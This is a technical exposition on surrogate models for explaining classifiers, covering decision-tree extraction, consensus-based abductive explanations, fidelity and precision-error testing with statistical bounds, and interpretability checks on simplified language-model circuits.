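J(T) = (share of rows on which T and κ disagree) + λ × (number of tests in T).

Any tree with an error has J of at least 1/m, while an exact tree with m − 1 tests has J = λ(m − 1). If λ is less than 1/(m(m − 1)), the exact tree has the lower J, so the tree that minimises J is a smallest exact tree. Minimising J is therefore NP-hard too.

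In the worked example, the best trees with zero, one, two and three tests make three, two, one and zero errors on the six rows. Each extra test lowers the error rate by 1/6 and raises the penalty by λ. The exact tree therefore minimizes the sum of the error rate and the penalty when λ is below 1/6, and a single leaf that gives every input the same class minimizes it when λ is above 1/6.

Even a perfect solver would not have found a better surrogate than ID3 did here. No exact tree has fewer than three tests, and there are four with three:

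- if a, then b, else c
- if b, then a, else d
- if c, then d, else a
- if d, then c, else b

Each of them is wrong on three of the 16 inputs, but no two are wrong on the same three. The smallest tree that matches the model on all 16 inputs has six tests, so a preference for small trees rules it out until the dataset has enough rows. A decision diagram needs only four tests, because different paths can share the tests of c and d. Vidal and Ferry list solvers for optimal diagrams.

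### Asking the model for more rows

An analyst with black-box access can add rows where the surrogate is wrong. Suppose the analyst in the example finds that the model outputs 0 for 0110 and 1 for 1011, and refits the tree to all eight rows. ID3 again tests a first. If a = 1, the new tree outputs 1 when b or d is 1. If a = 0, it outputs 1 when b is 0 and c is 1.

This tree has five tests and matches all eight rows, but it still disagrees with the model on inputs 0111, 0010 and 1001. The first tree was right about 0111 and 1001. Of the new tree's 13 explanations for the eight rows, eight are true of the model, about the same share as before. Correcting errors on particular inputs does not guarantee fewer errors overall, because the tree may also reclassify many other inputs.

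Further rounds help in this case. After the analyst adds the three new errors, ID3 splits on d first and produces a tree that is wrong only on 1101. Adding that row brings the training set to 12 of the 16 possible rows and gives a tree that matches the model everywhere. But the analyst could find all the errors only by checking the whole feature space, which is rarely possible with more features.

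The idea of querying a model to fit a simpler one goes back to the 1990s. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik proposed treating rule extraction as a learning problem in which the learner can query the network. They then applied this to trees in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, which describes their algorithm TREPAN. TREPAN deals with a weakness of ordinary tree-fitting, where each test leaves fewer rows for choosing the next one, so a program may have to choose tests near the bottom of a tree from only a handful of rows.

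TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training data with the network's answers. Before it chooses a test, it generates extra inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and asks the network to classify them. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 inputs for each test. It also chooses where to grow the tree next by calculating, for each unfinished leaf,

(share of inputs that reach the leaf) × (1 − fidelity on those inputs),

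and expanding the leaf with the highest value. A leaf that is wrong about many common inputs therefore comes before one that is wrong about a few rare ones.

TREPAN generates an input by drawing each feature's value separately, according to how often the values occur in the training data. This can produce combinations that never occur in practice. Querying the model on these inputs does little to improve the surrogate's fidelity on realistic inputs, but it is useful for formal explanations, which also cover unrealistic combinations.

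A single TREPAN test can involve several features, for example by requiring that at least two of three conditions hold. The algorithm avoids using the same feature in two such tests on one path, because generating an input might otherwise require solving a hard logical problem. This also makes the trees easier to explain, because when these tests share no features, an analyst can fix some features and check separately whether each test can still come out as the path requires.

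Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four datasets, limiting each tree to 15 tests. Fidelity on the test sets ranged from 85.7 per cent for DNA promoters to 95.9 per cent for voting records from the US Congress. For heart disease, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1 per cent of the test patients. It gave the correct diagnosis for 81.8 per cent of them, compared with 84.5 per cent for the network and 71.0 per cent for an ordinary tree trained on the true labels.

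These trees are not exact surrogates, because TREPAN stops when a leaf is probably almost pure or the tree reaches its size limit. An analyst who needs an exact match could keep splitting any leaf that still contains a misclassified row. TREPAC, a related algorithm from *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), adds a statistical guarantee. If the algorithm uses enough queries and the tree misclassifies few enough of them, the tree's error rate is probably below a chosen limit for inputs drawn in the same way as the queries.

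Exact extraction over the whole feature space is more realistic when the model is a tree. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs a tree perfectly by querying for counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a different class. The attack needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier method.

### Large trees for drone control

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) shows how large a tree may have to be to imitate a neural network closely. The networks steer a team of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. At each step, a drone can stay still or move in one of four directions. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 situations and the moves the networks chose in them, then fitted trees to this data.

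With five drones and a maximum depth of 15, the trees had about 1,800 tests each and agreed with the networks on 97.9 per cent of the situations in a separate set of 20,000. Raising the maximum depth to 20 increased agreement only to 98.3 per cent, while the number of tests grew to about 4,200 and the process became 71 per cent slower.

A tree with 1,800 tests is too large to take in at a glance, but its individual decisions are easy to explain. The tree has about 3,600 nodes and the situations have 50 features, so the deletion algorithm needs at most about 180,000 steps. Each path has at most 15 tests, so an abductive explanation that starts from the path needs at most 15 features. For human auditors, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the 8- to 15-node parts of the tree that lead to likely collisions.

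The choice of features mattered far more than the extra depth. Trees that used only a drone's raw observations, such as its position and velocity, reached a fidelity of 78.2 per cent at depth 15. The networks also receive messages, so they may respond differently to two situations with the same raw observations, while a tree without the messages must classify both the same way. Adding message features raised fidelity by 5.3 points, and adding spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised it by 11.2 points. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it would need many tests to approximate a distance from coordinates.

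These derived features have a drawback for formal explanations. A drone's position limits how far it can be from a target, so many combinations of feature values are impossible. An explanation that treats the features as independent must also hold for those combinations, so it may include conditions that no real situation requires.

Farooq and Iqbal wanted to prove safety properties of the trees and apply them to the networks. If the tree and the network disagree in a share ε of situations and a flight lasts H steps, their worst-case bound is that the probability of an accident is at most Hε higher under the network than under the tree. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, Hε is 4.2, so the bound is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

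They therefore also simulated the networks. For the safety properties they compared, the networks' probabilities differed from the trees' by at most 0.6 percentage points. The probability of capturing every target in time differed more, at 43.8 per cent for the trees and 48.2 per cent for the networks. Of the disagreements, 68 per cent occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range and only 7 per cent when it was close to a collision, a pattern that a single fidelity figure would not have shown.

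### Compact logic networks

Surrogates other than trees can also be compact. One example is a *differentiable logic network*, a network of simple logical operations, such as AND and OR, trained in much the same way as a neural network. Its first layer compares numerical features with thresholds. The next layers consist of gates that each combine two binary values, and a final layer counts how many of the gates assigned to each class output 1. The network predicts the class with the highest count.

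Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, trained differentiable logic networks on 20 datasets, using a conventional neural network as the "teacher". On a diabetes dataset, their most accurate distilled network needed 42 operations to classify an input, compared with about 15,600 for the teacher.

However, these networks are not meant to be exact surrogates. They are trained on both the teacher's answers and the true labels, and Suh and Jha measure accuracy on the true labels, not fidelity to the teacher. On two datasets the logic network was more accurate than its teacher, so the two must disagree on some inputs. On the Letter dataset, the teacher's accuracy was 97.0 per cent and the best distilled network's was 75.5 per cent, so they must disagree on at least 21 per cent of the test inputs when every class is weighted equally.

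Suh and Jha explain individual decisions by tracing which gates are active. In one example, a network classifies a patient as having hepatitis C because the count for "disease" is 8 and the count for "healthy" is 7. Suh and Jha trace the active gates for "disease" back to conditions on three blood measurements and give those conditions as the reason for the result. This shows how the network reached its answer but does not prove that the three conditions guarantee it. The network also uses a fourth measurement, and changing it might raise the count for "healthy", a possibility that a weak abductive explanation would have to rule out.

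Checking whether a set of features is a weak abductive explanation can be hard even for a network with a single layer of gates. Suppose each gate is an OR of two feature values, such as "a = 1 or c = 0", and the network outputs 1 when more than k of these OR gates are true. The final layer can do this by comparing the number of true OR gates with k gates that are always true, and choosing class 0 in a tie. Take any input with output 0. The empty set of features is a weak abductive explanation of that output exactly when no input makes more than k OR gates true. Deciding whether such an input exists is the NP-complete problem MAX-2-SAT, so checking explanations for these networks is co-NP-hard.

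Small networks can still be easy to explain in practice. If a network depends on only ten yes-or-no values, an analyst can check all 1,024 combinations or rewrite the network as a tree. Explaining larger networks in polynomial time requires restrictions on their structure, such as those that define a d-DNNF. Suh and Jha's training method does not enforce these restrictions, and the network's final layer takes a vote, as a random forest does.

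## What the data guarantee whichever surrogate is chosen

In the example with four features a, b, c and d, four different trees with three tests each matched the model on all six rows. Nothing in the dataset favours one tree over another, yet they explain the row 1111 differently:

| Tree | Abductive explanations of row 1111 |
|---|---|
| if a, then b, else c | {a, b} and {b, c} |
| if b, then a, else d | {a, b} and {a, d} |
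| if c, then d, else a | {c, d} and {a, d} |
| if d, then c, else b | {c, d} and {b, c} |

The model outputs 1 when (a and b) or (c and d) is true. Each tree therefore gives one true explanation and one false one, and the four trees have no explanation in common.

A looser form of this problem is known as the Rashomon effect, which Leo Breiman described in 2001. Many models can predict about equally well while using the features differently. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) points out that when data allow several near-optimal models, they also allow several conflicting explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where such models make the same decision about an input but base it on different features. Exact surrogates agree on every row of the dataset, so on those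 rows they can differ only in which features they base their decisions on.

### More data can remove a true explanation

Amgoud and colleagues show that an explanation can also disappear when the dataset grows. Their example has two yes-or-no features and a model that outputs the value of feature 2. The analyst first fits a surrogate, σ₁, to the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). σ₁ misclassifies the next row to arrive, (1, 0), so the analyst fits a second surrogate, σ₂, to all three rows.

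| Input | κ | σ₁ | σ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

σ₁ explains the row (0, 1) by "feature 2 = 1", which is true of the model. σ₂ outputs 1 only for (0, 1), so its explanation needs both features. The analyst lost the shorter explanation only because σ₂ happens to put (1, 1) in class 0; the new row did not contradict it. σ₂ also gives the row (0, 0) a true explanation, "feature 2 = 0", that σ₁ did not support. A tree that tests only feature 2 would have matched both datasets and given both explanations from the start.

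An explainer is *monotonic* if adding rows to the dataset never removes any of the explanations it gives for a row. (This is unrelated to monotone classifiers, whose class never falls when a feature rises.) The surrogate explainer is not monotonic, as the example shows. Someone who was given a reason last year may get a different one this year because the dataset has grown, even though the model has not changed and the old reason was correct.

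Explanations checked only against the rows are not monotonic either. If the dataset contains (0, 0) with class 0 and (0, 1) with class 1, the only minimal explanation of the first row is "feature 2 = 0". Adding (1, 0) with class 1 makes that explanation false. Amgoud and colleagues use this case to prove that an explainer cannot be monotonic if it gives every row an explanation and each explanation is minimal for the dataset.

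### Explanations that hold in every extension

The model and every exact surrogate are extensions of the dataset, meaning classifiers on the whole feature space that agree with it. With two classes, a dataset that leaves out u inputs has 2ᵘ extensions. In the loan example, the dataset of rows a, d, g and h leaves out four inputs, so it has 16 extensions. The analyst does not know which one is the model, but an explanation that holds in all 16 must hold for the model.

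Let X be a set of features and v a row of class c. Then X is a weak abductive explanation of v in every extension exactly when every input that matches v on X is a row of the dataset with class c. This condition is sufficient because every extension agrees with the dataset on its rows. It is also necessary, because if a matching input is missing from the dataset, some extension gives it another class, and the explanation fails there.

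For applicant h, "steady income and savings" meets the condition because only g and h match this description, and both are in the dataset as approvals. "Steady income" alone does not meet the condition because e and f also match it, and neither is in the dataset.

Mencía and colleagues reach the same explanations differently, using an operation from propositional logic called *consensus*. The dataset contains approvals for g, who has an income and savings but no guarantor, and h, who has all three. Since a guarantor is either present or absent, the model must approve everyone with an income and savings.

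In general, let feature i have the possible values u₁, …, uₖ. Suppose that for each value uⱼ there is a weak abductive explanation of class c of the form

xᵢ = uⱼ and Γⱼ,

where Γⱼ stands for conditions on other features. The consensus is then

Γ₁ and Γ₂ and … and Γₖ,

with feature i gone. An input that meets all these conditions has one of the k values for feature i, so it matches the explanation for that value and has class c. The conditions must not contradict each other, or no input could meet them. If age has three bands, the analyst needs an explanation for each band before dropping age.

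A *consensus-based explanation* is one that can be derived by applying this operation any number of times, starting from the full rows of one class. Mencía and colleagues illustrate it with six rows:

| Row | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Rows 1 and 2 differ only in x₃, so their consensus is "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0". Rows 1 and 4 differ only in x₁, which gives "x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0". Rows 2 and 3 give "x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1". Combining the last two results to remove x₃ gives the first one again. Row 1 therefore has three consensus-based explanations: {1, 2}, {2, 3} and the full row.

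A check against the rows alone would also accept {1}, since every row with x₁ = 0 has class 0. But the dataset has no row for the input (0, 1, 0), so surrogates can differ on its class. The set {2, 3} explains row 1 whichever class a surrogate gives that input. The other explanation is {1} if the class is 0 and {1, 2} if it is 1. The set {1, 2} is a weak abductive explanation in both cases, but feature 2 is unnecessary in the first. A consensus-based explanation is therefore guaranteed to be true, but it may be longer than necessary.

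### Why these are the only guaranteed explanations

Mencía and colleagues prove that a dataset-based weak abductive explanation is certain to remain valid however the dataset is enlarged if and only if it is consensus-based. The same condition is necessary and sufficient for the explanation to be certain to be true of the model, whatever the model is.

Both follow from the lemma that an explanation is consensus-based exactly when every input that matches it is a row of the dataset with the right class. One direction holds because the process starts from full rows, each of which matches only itself, and every input that matches a consensus also matches one of the explanations used to form it.

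For the other direction, suppose the dataset contains every matching input. If two yes-or-no features are free, four rows match. Consensus on one free feature merges them into two explanations, and consensus on the other merges those two into one. With more free features, the same process takes more rounds.

The second theorem follows because the lemma's condition is the same as the condition for an explanation to hold in every extension. The first theorem follows because a later row could refute an explanation exactly when the dataset lacks some input that matches it.

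Consensus-based explanations are also coherent, because they are all true of the same model. They are irrefutable too, since any explanation of another class that overlapped with one of them would match a row that contradicts it.

### Finding them by counting

The lemma turns the test into a count. Let Dᵢ be the set of possible values of feature i, and let the dataset contain no duplicate rows. A set X is a consensus-based explanation of row v, with class c, exactly when

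number of rows of class c that match v on X = product of |Dᵢ| over all features i not in X.

The right-hand side is the number of matching inputs in the feature space. For row 1 in the last example, {2, 3} leaves one yes-or-no feature free, so two rows must match, and rows 1 and 4 do. The set {1} leaves two features free, so four rows must match, but only three do.

One count takes O(mn) time for m rows and n features. The deletion algorithm makes n such counts, so it finds a minimal consensus-based explanation in O(mn²) time.

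Finding all the consensus-based explanations of a row v is also fast, because there are at most m. If X is one of them, changing every feature of v outside X to another value gives an instance that still matches v on X, so it must be a row of the dataset. That row agrees with v on exactly the features in X, so different explanations correspond to different rows.

This also gives the algorithm, which takes the set of features on which each row of class c agrees with v and applies the counting test to that set. There are at most m such sets, and the total time is O(m²n), even when the algorithm also selects the minimal or smallest explanations. By contrast, finding a smallest ordinary dataset-based explanation is NP-hard, and the number of such explanations can be exponential.

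### The price in rows

These running times are polynomial in the size of the dataset, but short explanations require an enormous dataset. Freeing k yes-or-no features takes 2ᵏ rows, all of the same class. With 36 such features, an explanation that uses five leaves 31 free, which takes 2³¹ rows (about 2.1 billion). A dataset of m rows can therefore free at most log₂ m features, and doubling its size raises that limit by one.

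Mencía and colleagues measured the length of the explanations on three standard datasets, treating the recorded classes as the model's outputs. Besides the zoo data, they used kr-vs-kp, which describes chess positions, and car, which sorts cars into four categories.

| | zoo | kr-vs-kp | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 16 | 36 | 6 |
| Distinct rows | 59 | 3,196 | 1,728 |
| Inputs in the feature space | 196,608 | about 68.7 billion | 1,728 |
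| Consensus-based explanations per row, on average | 3.03 | 11.86 | 24.12 |
| Features in a row's smallest explanation, on average | 14.98 | 33.68 | 2.10 |
| Features in the smallest explanation of any row | 14 | 31 | 1 |

For 16 of the 59 animals, the only consensus-based explanation is the full row. In kr-vs-kp, the number of rows would in principle allow 11 free features, but the best explanation leaves only five free. This requires 32 positions that agree on 31 features and cover every combination of the other five, and real data rarely contain such a set of rows.

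The car dataset contains every possible input, so its consensus-based explanations are exactly the weak abductive explanations of the classifier. These are short, so the long explanations for the other two datasets come from missing rows. The classifiers for those datasets may well have short explanations that the data cannot confirm.

In a second experiment, Mencía and colleagues used car and two smaller datasets, with 64 inputs each, that also cover their whole feature spaces. They started with a random 5 per cent of each dataset's rows, added rows in steps of 5 per cent, and tracked the size of the smallest explanations of the initial rows. The explanations shrank gradually on the two smaller datasets, but on car they shrank mostly near the end.

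Much of that delay comes from the number of rows an explanation needs. Explaining a car's class by two features leaves four free, each with three or four values, so at least 108 specific rows must be in the sample. If the sample is a random 95 per cent of all inputs, the chance that it includes all of those rows is below half a per cent. Mencía and colleagues expect faster progress from choosing new rows near the input to be explained, but leave strategies for doing so to future work.

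They say these explanations have to be long to provide the guarantee. They suggest using them to check shorter explanations from other methods, and do not propose replacing those methods. That seems the right role, because few people who are refused a loan would want a reason that lists 34 of 36 features, however certain it is.

### What remains cheap to establish

The guarantee is hard to obtain only for abductive explanations. A contrastive explanation found in the rows always identifies a change that alters the prediction, although more data may show that a smaller change is enough. In the example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, which has data for seven of 16 inputs, the contrastive explanations for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. Over all 16 inputs, they are {2} and {1, 4}. Changing features 1 and 2 together still alters the prediction, but changing feature 2 alone is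 enough.

The tree fitted to the same seven rows tests only feature 1, so its contrastive explanation is {1}. This is false, because changing feature 1 alone does not change the model's class. A surrogate can therefore produce a wrong contrastive explanation where a correct one could have been derived from the rows, so an analyst asking "why not?" does better to start from the data.

With black-box access, it is also easy to check whether a feature is *necessary* for a decision, meaning that it occurs in every abductive explanation of that decision. Mencía and colleagues prove that feature i is necessary for v exactly when changing feature i alone can change the model's class. If it can, any explanation without feature i would also match the changed input, which has a different class, so the explanation would be false. If it can't, the remaining n − 1 features are a weak abductive explanation,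 and some subset of them is an abductive explanation without feature i.

The test takes at most |Dᵢ| − 1 queries per feature, so a yes-or-no feature needs only one. If a decision has 36 such features, 36 queries determine which are necessary, whatever kind of classifier the model is. For many families of classifiers, answering the same question from a description of the model is NP-hard.

This would have helped the auditor in the earlier example, where the ID3 tree never tested feature d. The row 0011 has class 1. One query shows that 0010 has class 0, so d is necessary for the decision on 0011, although it appears in none of the surrogate's explanations.

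A negative result is less informative. For the row 1111, changing d alone leaves the class at 1, so d is not necessary, but it still occurs in {c, d}, one of the model's two abductive explanations. An auditor who wants to rule out any influence of nationality therefore needs more than this test.

Someone who has only the dataset can still settle some of these questions. Mencía and colleagues give three rules for a row v:

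- If some consensus-based explanation leaves out feature i, then i is not necessary.
- If a row of another class differs from v only in feature i, then i is necessary.
- If a consensus-based explanation X and the features on which a row of another class differs from v have only feature i in common, then i occurs in at least one abductive explanation of the model.

The third rule works because X contains an abductive explanation, which must include a feature on which the two rows differ, and i is the only such feature in X.

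Suppose a dataset has four yes-or-no features and four rows: 0000 and 0010 with class 0, and 0110 and 1000 with class 1. For the row 0000, the consensus-based explanations are {1, 2, 4} and the full row, so feature 3 is not necessary. The row 1000 has a different class and differs from 0000 only in feature 1, so feature 1 is necessary. The row 0110 also has a different class and differs from 0000 in features 2 and 3. Of these, only feature 2 is in {1, 2, 4}, so feature 2 occurs in some abductive explanation. The data do not determine whether feature 2 is necessary, and they determine nothing about feature 4. Queries on 0100 and 0001 would show whether features 2 and 4, respectively, are necessary.

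On average, these rules settled the question of necessity for about 1.6 of the 16 features per animal in the zoo data, 3.8 of 36 per row in kr-vs-kp, and all six in car. Finding all the consensus-based explanations of a row and applying the rules took 2.13 seconds on average for kr-vs-kp and less for the others.

### How much a shorter explanation assumes

If a surrogate's explanation is not consensus-based, at least one input that matches it is missing from the dataset, and the surrogate supplied that input's class. The counting test finds the number of such inputs by subtracting the number of matching rows from the number of matching inputs. For the antelope in the zoo data, "gives milk" matches 98,304 inputs. The dataset has only 59 distinct rows, so the explanation depends on assumed classes for at least 98,245 inputs.

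The assumption may still be good. In the loan example, the reasons "no steady income" for refusing applicant a and "steady income" for approving applicant h each depend on two unseen inputs. Knowing that the bank's model is monotone confirms the first explanation but not the second, which is false for applicant e.

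## Testing a surrogate's explanations against the model

An analyst who can query the model can check the surrogate's explanations against it. The usual check is fidelity, the share of a set of inputs on which the surrogate and the model agree. A fidelity figure means little unless the analyst also states which inputs were used to measure it.

### Fidelity on three sets of inputs

In the loan example, the tree that ID3 fits to rows a, d, g and h tests only for a steady income. It disagrees with the bank's model on one input, applicant e, who has an income but no savings or guarantor.

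- On the fitting data, its fidelity is 100 per cent. Every exact surrogate reaches this figure by construction, so it reveals nothing about other inputs.
- On fresh data from the same source, such as next month's applicants, fidelity depends on how common applicants like e are. If they make up 2 per cent of the total, it is 98 per cent.
- On inputs drawn uniformly from the feature space, it is 7/8, or 87.5 per cent.

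Fidelity on fresh data shows how often the surrogate will match the model on new applicants. Testing on points drawn uniformly from the feature space comes closer to checking a formal explanation, which applies to the whole space.

### What a test with no disagreements proves

Suppose surrogate and model disagree on a share p of the inputs from some source. The probability that N independent draws from this source show no disagreement is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

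(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After N draws without a disagreement, the analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 3/N. For N = 3,000 that is 0.1 per cent. One disagreement among the draws raises the limit to about 4.7/N, or 0.16 per cent. The calculation assumes that the analyst finished the surrogate before drawing the test inputs, so rows that helped to fit it do not count.

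The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same source as the test inputs. Suppose the model has 20 yes-or-no features, one of which is whether the applicant has a bank account, and every past applicant had one. The surrogate could be wrong about all 524,288 inputs without an account and still pass any test on past applicants. If the bank then starts lending to people without accounts, the test doesn't show how accurate the surrogate is for them.

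Uniform draws cover the whole feature space, but a surrogate's errors can still be concentrated in the small part that one explanation covers. An explanation that fixes ten yes-or-no features matches one input in 1,024 (just under 0.1 per cent). A surrogate that disagrees with the model on 0.1 per cent of all inputs could therefore be wrong about almost every input that matches one of its explanations.

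### Testing the explanation itself

It is more informative to test the explanation directly. Given an explanation X of an input v, the analyst keeps the features in X at their values in v, draws random values for the others, queries the model, and reports the share of answers that keep the class. The remaining share estimates what Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, call the *precision error*:

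ε(X) = Pr[κ(z) ≠ κ(v), given that zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X],

where z is a random input.

The tree's explanation for applicant h's approval is "steady income". The model approves three of the four inputs with steady income, so the explanation's error under uniform draws is 25 per cent. Ten draws have a 94 per cent chance of including the fourth input, applicant e, whose rejection proves the explanation false.

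An explanation can be false even if a test finds no exceptions. If 30 yes-or-no features are free and only one matching input has another class, 3,000 draws have about three chances in a million of finding it. If the draws find no exceptions, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.1 per cent of matching inputs are exceptions. With 11 or fewer free features, there are at most 2,048 matching inputs, so checking them all takes fewer queries than 3,000 draws and establishes whether the explanation is true.

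An analyst who tests many explanations needs a wider margin, because each one could pass by chance. For 95 per cent confidence across 100 explanations at once, the limit for each becomes ln(100/0.05)/N, or about 7.6/N.

The result also depends on how the analyst draws the free features. Uniform draws give every combination the same weight. To measure the error among real applicants, the analyst has to collect applicants who match the explanation. If one in 100 matches, finding 3,000 matches requires 300,000 applicants. Copying v's values for the features in X into randomly chosen real rows needs less data, but it can produce combinations that no applicant has.

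### Searching for the explanation with the smallest error

If an explanation fails the test, another of the same length might do better. Koriche and colleagues look for the explanation with the smallest error among those with at most k features. They draw a sample of inputs, record the model's predictions, and consider rules of the form "if the input matches v on the features in X, output v's class; otherwise, output the other class". A constraint solver then finds the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

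For n yes-or-no features, a sample of

(2/ε²) · [k ln n + ln(2/δ)]

inputs is enough for the rule's error rate to be within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 60 features, k = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 4,800 queries.

A rule with few errors overall can still be a bad explanation. Suppose a model puts 10 per cent of inputs in class 1, in a pattern that no five features capture. A five-feature rule for one of these inputs matches 1/32 of the feature space and is wrong on 90 per cent of those matches. It is right on 90 per cent of all other inputs, so its overall error rate is only 12.5 per cent. Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only on average over inputs, so the analyst should test the chosen explanation separately.

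The method was tested on neural networks trained on 25 datasets. It explained 100 inputs from each dataset, using at most five features per explanation. The average precision error was below 20 per cent on 20 datasets and below 10 per cent on nine, but it reached 66 per cent on data about primary tumours. Errors for Anchors ranged from 28 to 97 per cent, partly because its rules sometimes predicted a different class from the model's. The solver used its full limit of 60 seconds on most datasets. A faster version, which ignores some of the rule's possible mistakes, was often nearly as accurate.

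### Guarantees from queries alone

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, relate a surrogate tree's error to the error of its explanations. If the tree disagrees with the model on at most εδ/2 of uniformly drawn inputs, then for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs, the input's path through the tree is an explanation with precision error at most ε. An analyst who wants precision errors of at most 5 per cent for 90 per cent of inputs therefore needs a tree that disagrees with the model on at most 0.25 per cent of inputs.

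Every input follows exactly one path, so the disagreement rate on an input's path, averaged over random inputs, equals the tree's overall disagreement rate, which is at most εδ/2. By Markov's inequality, at most a share δ/2 of inputs can follow a path with a disagreement rate above ε. The tree also disagrees with the model on at most a share εδ/2 of inputs, and the two shares add up to at most δ.

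This argument does not apply to minimal abductive explanations, because they can overlap. One input on which the tree and the model disagree can be an exception to many of them. An analyst who shortens a path should test the shorter explanation against the model.

A tree this accurate may be too large to build, so Blanc and colleagues build only the path that the input v follows. They measure how likely the model's answer is to change when some feature values change at random. At each step, their algorithm queries the model to estimate which feature would reduce this probability most if fixed, then fixes that feature at its value in v. Finally, it tests the explanation on random inputs and returns nothing if the error is too high.

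They prove that, for most inputs, the number of queries and the length of the explanation are polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the average length of the model's smallest exact explanations. The number of queries also depends polynomially on the number of features, but the length does not. Anchors has no such guarantee. If the model is the XOR of two features among many, fixing any single feature leaves the outcome at 50-50, so the greedy search in Anchors has no basis for choosing which feature to add first and may add every irrelevant one.

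The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. It covers only yes-or-no features and uniform draws, and Koriche and colleagues call the running time prohibitive. Combining the proof's bounds gives a length limit that grows with the 30th power of 1/ε. For ε = 0.1, that factor alone is 10³⁰, far more than the number of features in any dataset.

### Fidelity leaf by leaf

A single fidelity figure does not show where a tree disagrees with the model. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool for reasoning about decision trees, including surrogates for other models. It defines the fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the model gives the leaf's class to an input that reaches it. In the loan example, with inputs drawn uniformly, the income-only tree has a fidelity of 100 per cent at the leaf for applicants without an income and 75 per cent at the leaf for those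 with one. An analyst would therefore know to distrust the tree's reasons for approvals but not for refusals.

The estimate needs fresh inputs, because an exact surrogate has 100 per cent fidelity at every leaf on its fitting data. It also needs many inputs at each leaf. The largest depth-15 trees for the simulated drones had about 1,800 leaves, so the test set of 20,000 situations provided an average of only 11 per leaf. Even if all 11 agree, the disagreement rate at that leaf could be as high as 24 per cent. An explanation that drops features from a path also covers inputs at other leaves, so fidelity at one leaf is not enough to judge it.

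### Adding counterexamples and refitting

When a test finds an exception to an explanation, the analyst can add it to the dataset with the model's output, refit the surrogate and test again. No row of the dataset can contradict an explanation from an exact surrogate, so the refitted surrogate cannot produce the refuted explanation again.

However, as the example with four features showed, refitting can introduce new errors, and the process may end only when the dataset contains most of the feature space.

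Each round needs fresh test inputs, because the inputs that failed earlier rounds have been added to the fitting data. An analyst who keeps testing until a round shows no disagreements has several chances to pass by luck. Allowing for up to 20 rounds raises the 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate from 3/N to ln(20/0.05)/N, or about 6/N.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, applied a similar procedure to parts of a language model about the size of GPT-2. The goal was to find a small *circuit*, a subset of the network's connections, that could choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. When a circuit failed on new prompts, Somani added those prompts to the data used to select the next circuit.

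| Prompts used for selection | Fresh prompts | Quotation marks: correct | Brackets: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit passed only once it kept all 144 of the network's attention heads, which left it hardly simpler than the original. The quotation circuits passed two tests before one failed on a single prompt. This failure is consistent with the bound, since 256 correct answers in a row still allow an error rate of 1.2 per cent.

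### Perfect agreement on the data and errors elsewhere

Random tests can miss an exception that a solver would find. In another experiment, Somani took two circuits from earlier research, one for quotation marks and one for brackets, and fitted a small neural network to each circuit's answers. Somani then constructed a short program for each as a proposed explanation. Both programs agreed with all the data used to fit or select them. A solver then searched a larger but limited set of inputs for cases where each program differed from its small network.

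The solver found no counterexample for the bracket program, which proved it equivalent on the whole set. The quotation program failed on the sequence of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. For that input, the circuit and the small network both output a single quotation mark, while the program output a double one.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models still match the originals when the type of input changes. They trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. They then simplified how the models decide which earlier brackets to attend to, for example by reducing 32-dimensional internal vectors to four dimensions. On the kinds of sequence seen in training, the simplified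 models made almost exactly the same predictions as the originals. On sequences with new bracket structures, the simplified models often gave different answers from the originals, which remained almost perfect.

They found a similar gap in code-completion models trained only on Java. When the task was to repeat an earlier word, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original to 75 per cent in Java and 61 per cent in unfamiliar programming languages. However, agreement was no worse on Java code with deeper nesting.

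Simplified models can be more accurate than the original on new inputs. When Friedman and colleagues made the bracket models attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, the simplified models were slightly more accurate than the originals on deeper nesting. They still predicted the originals' outputs poorly, because they got some cases right that the originals got wrong.

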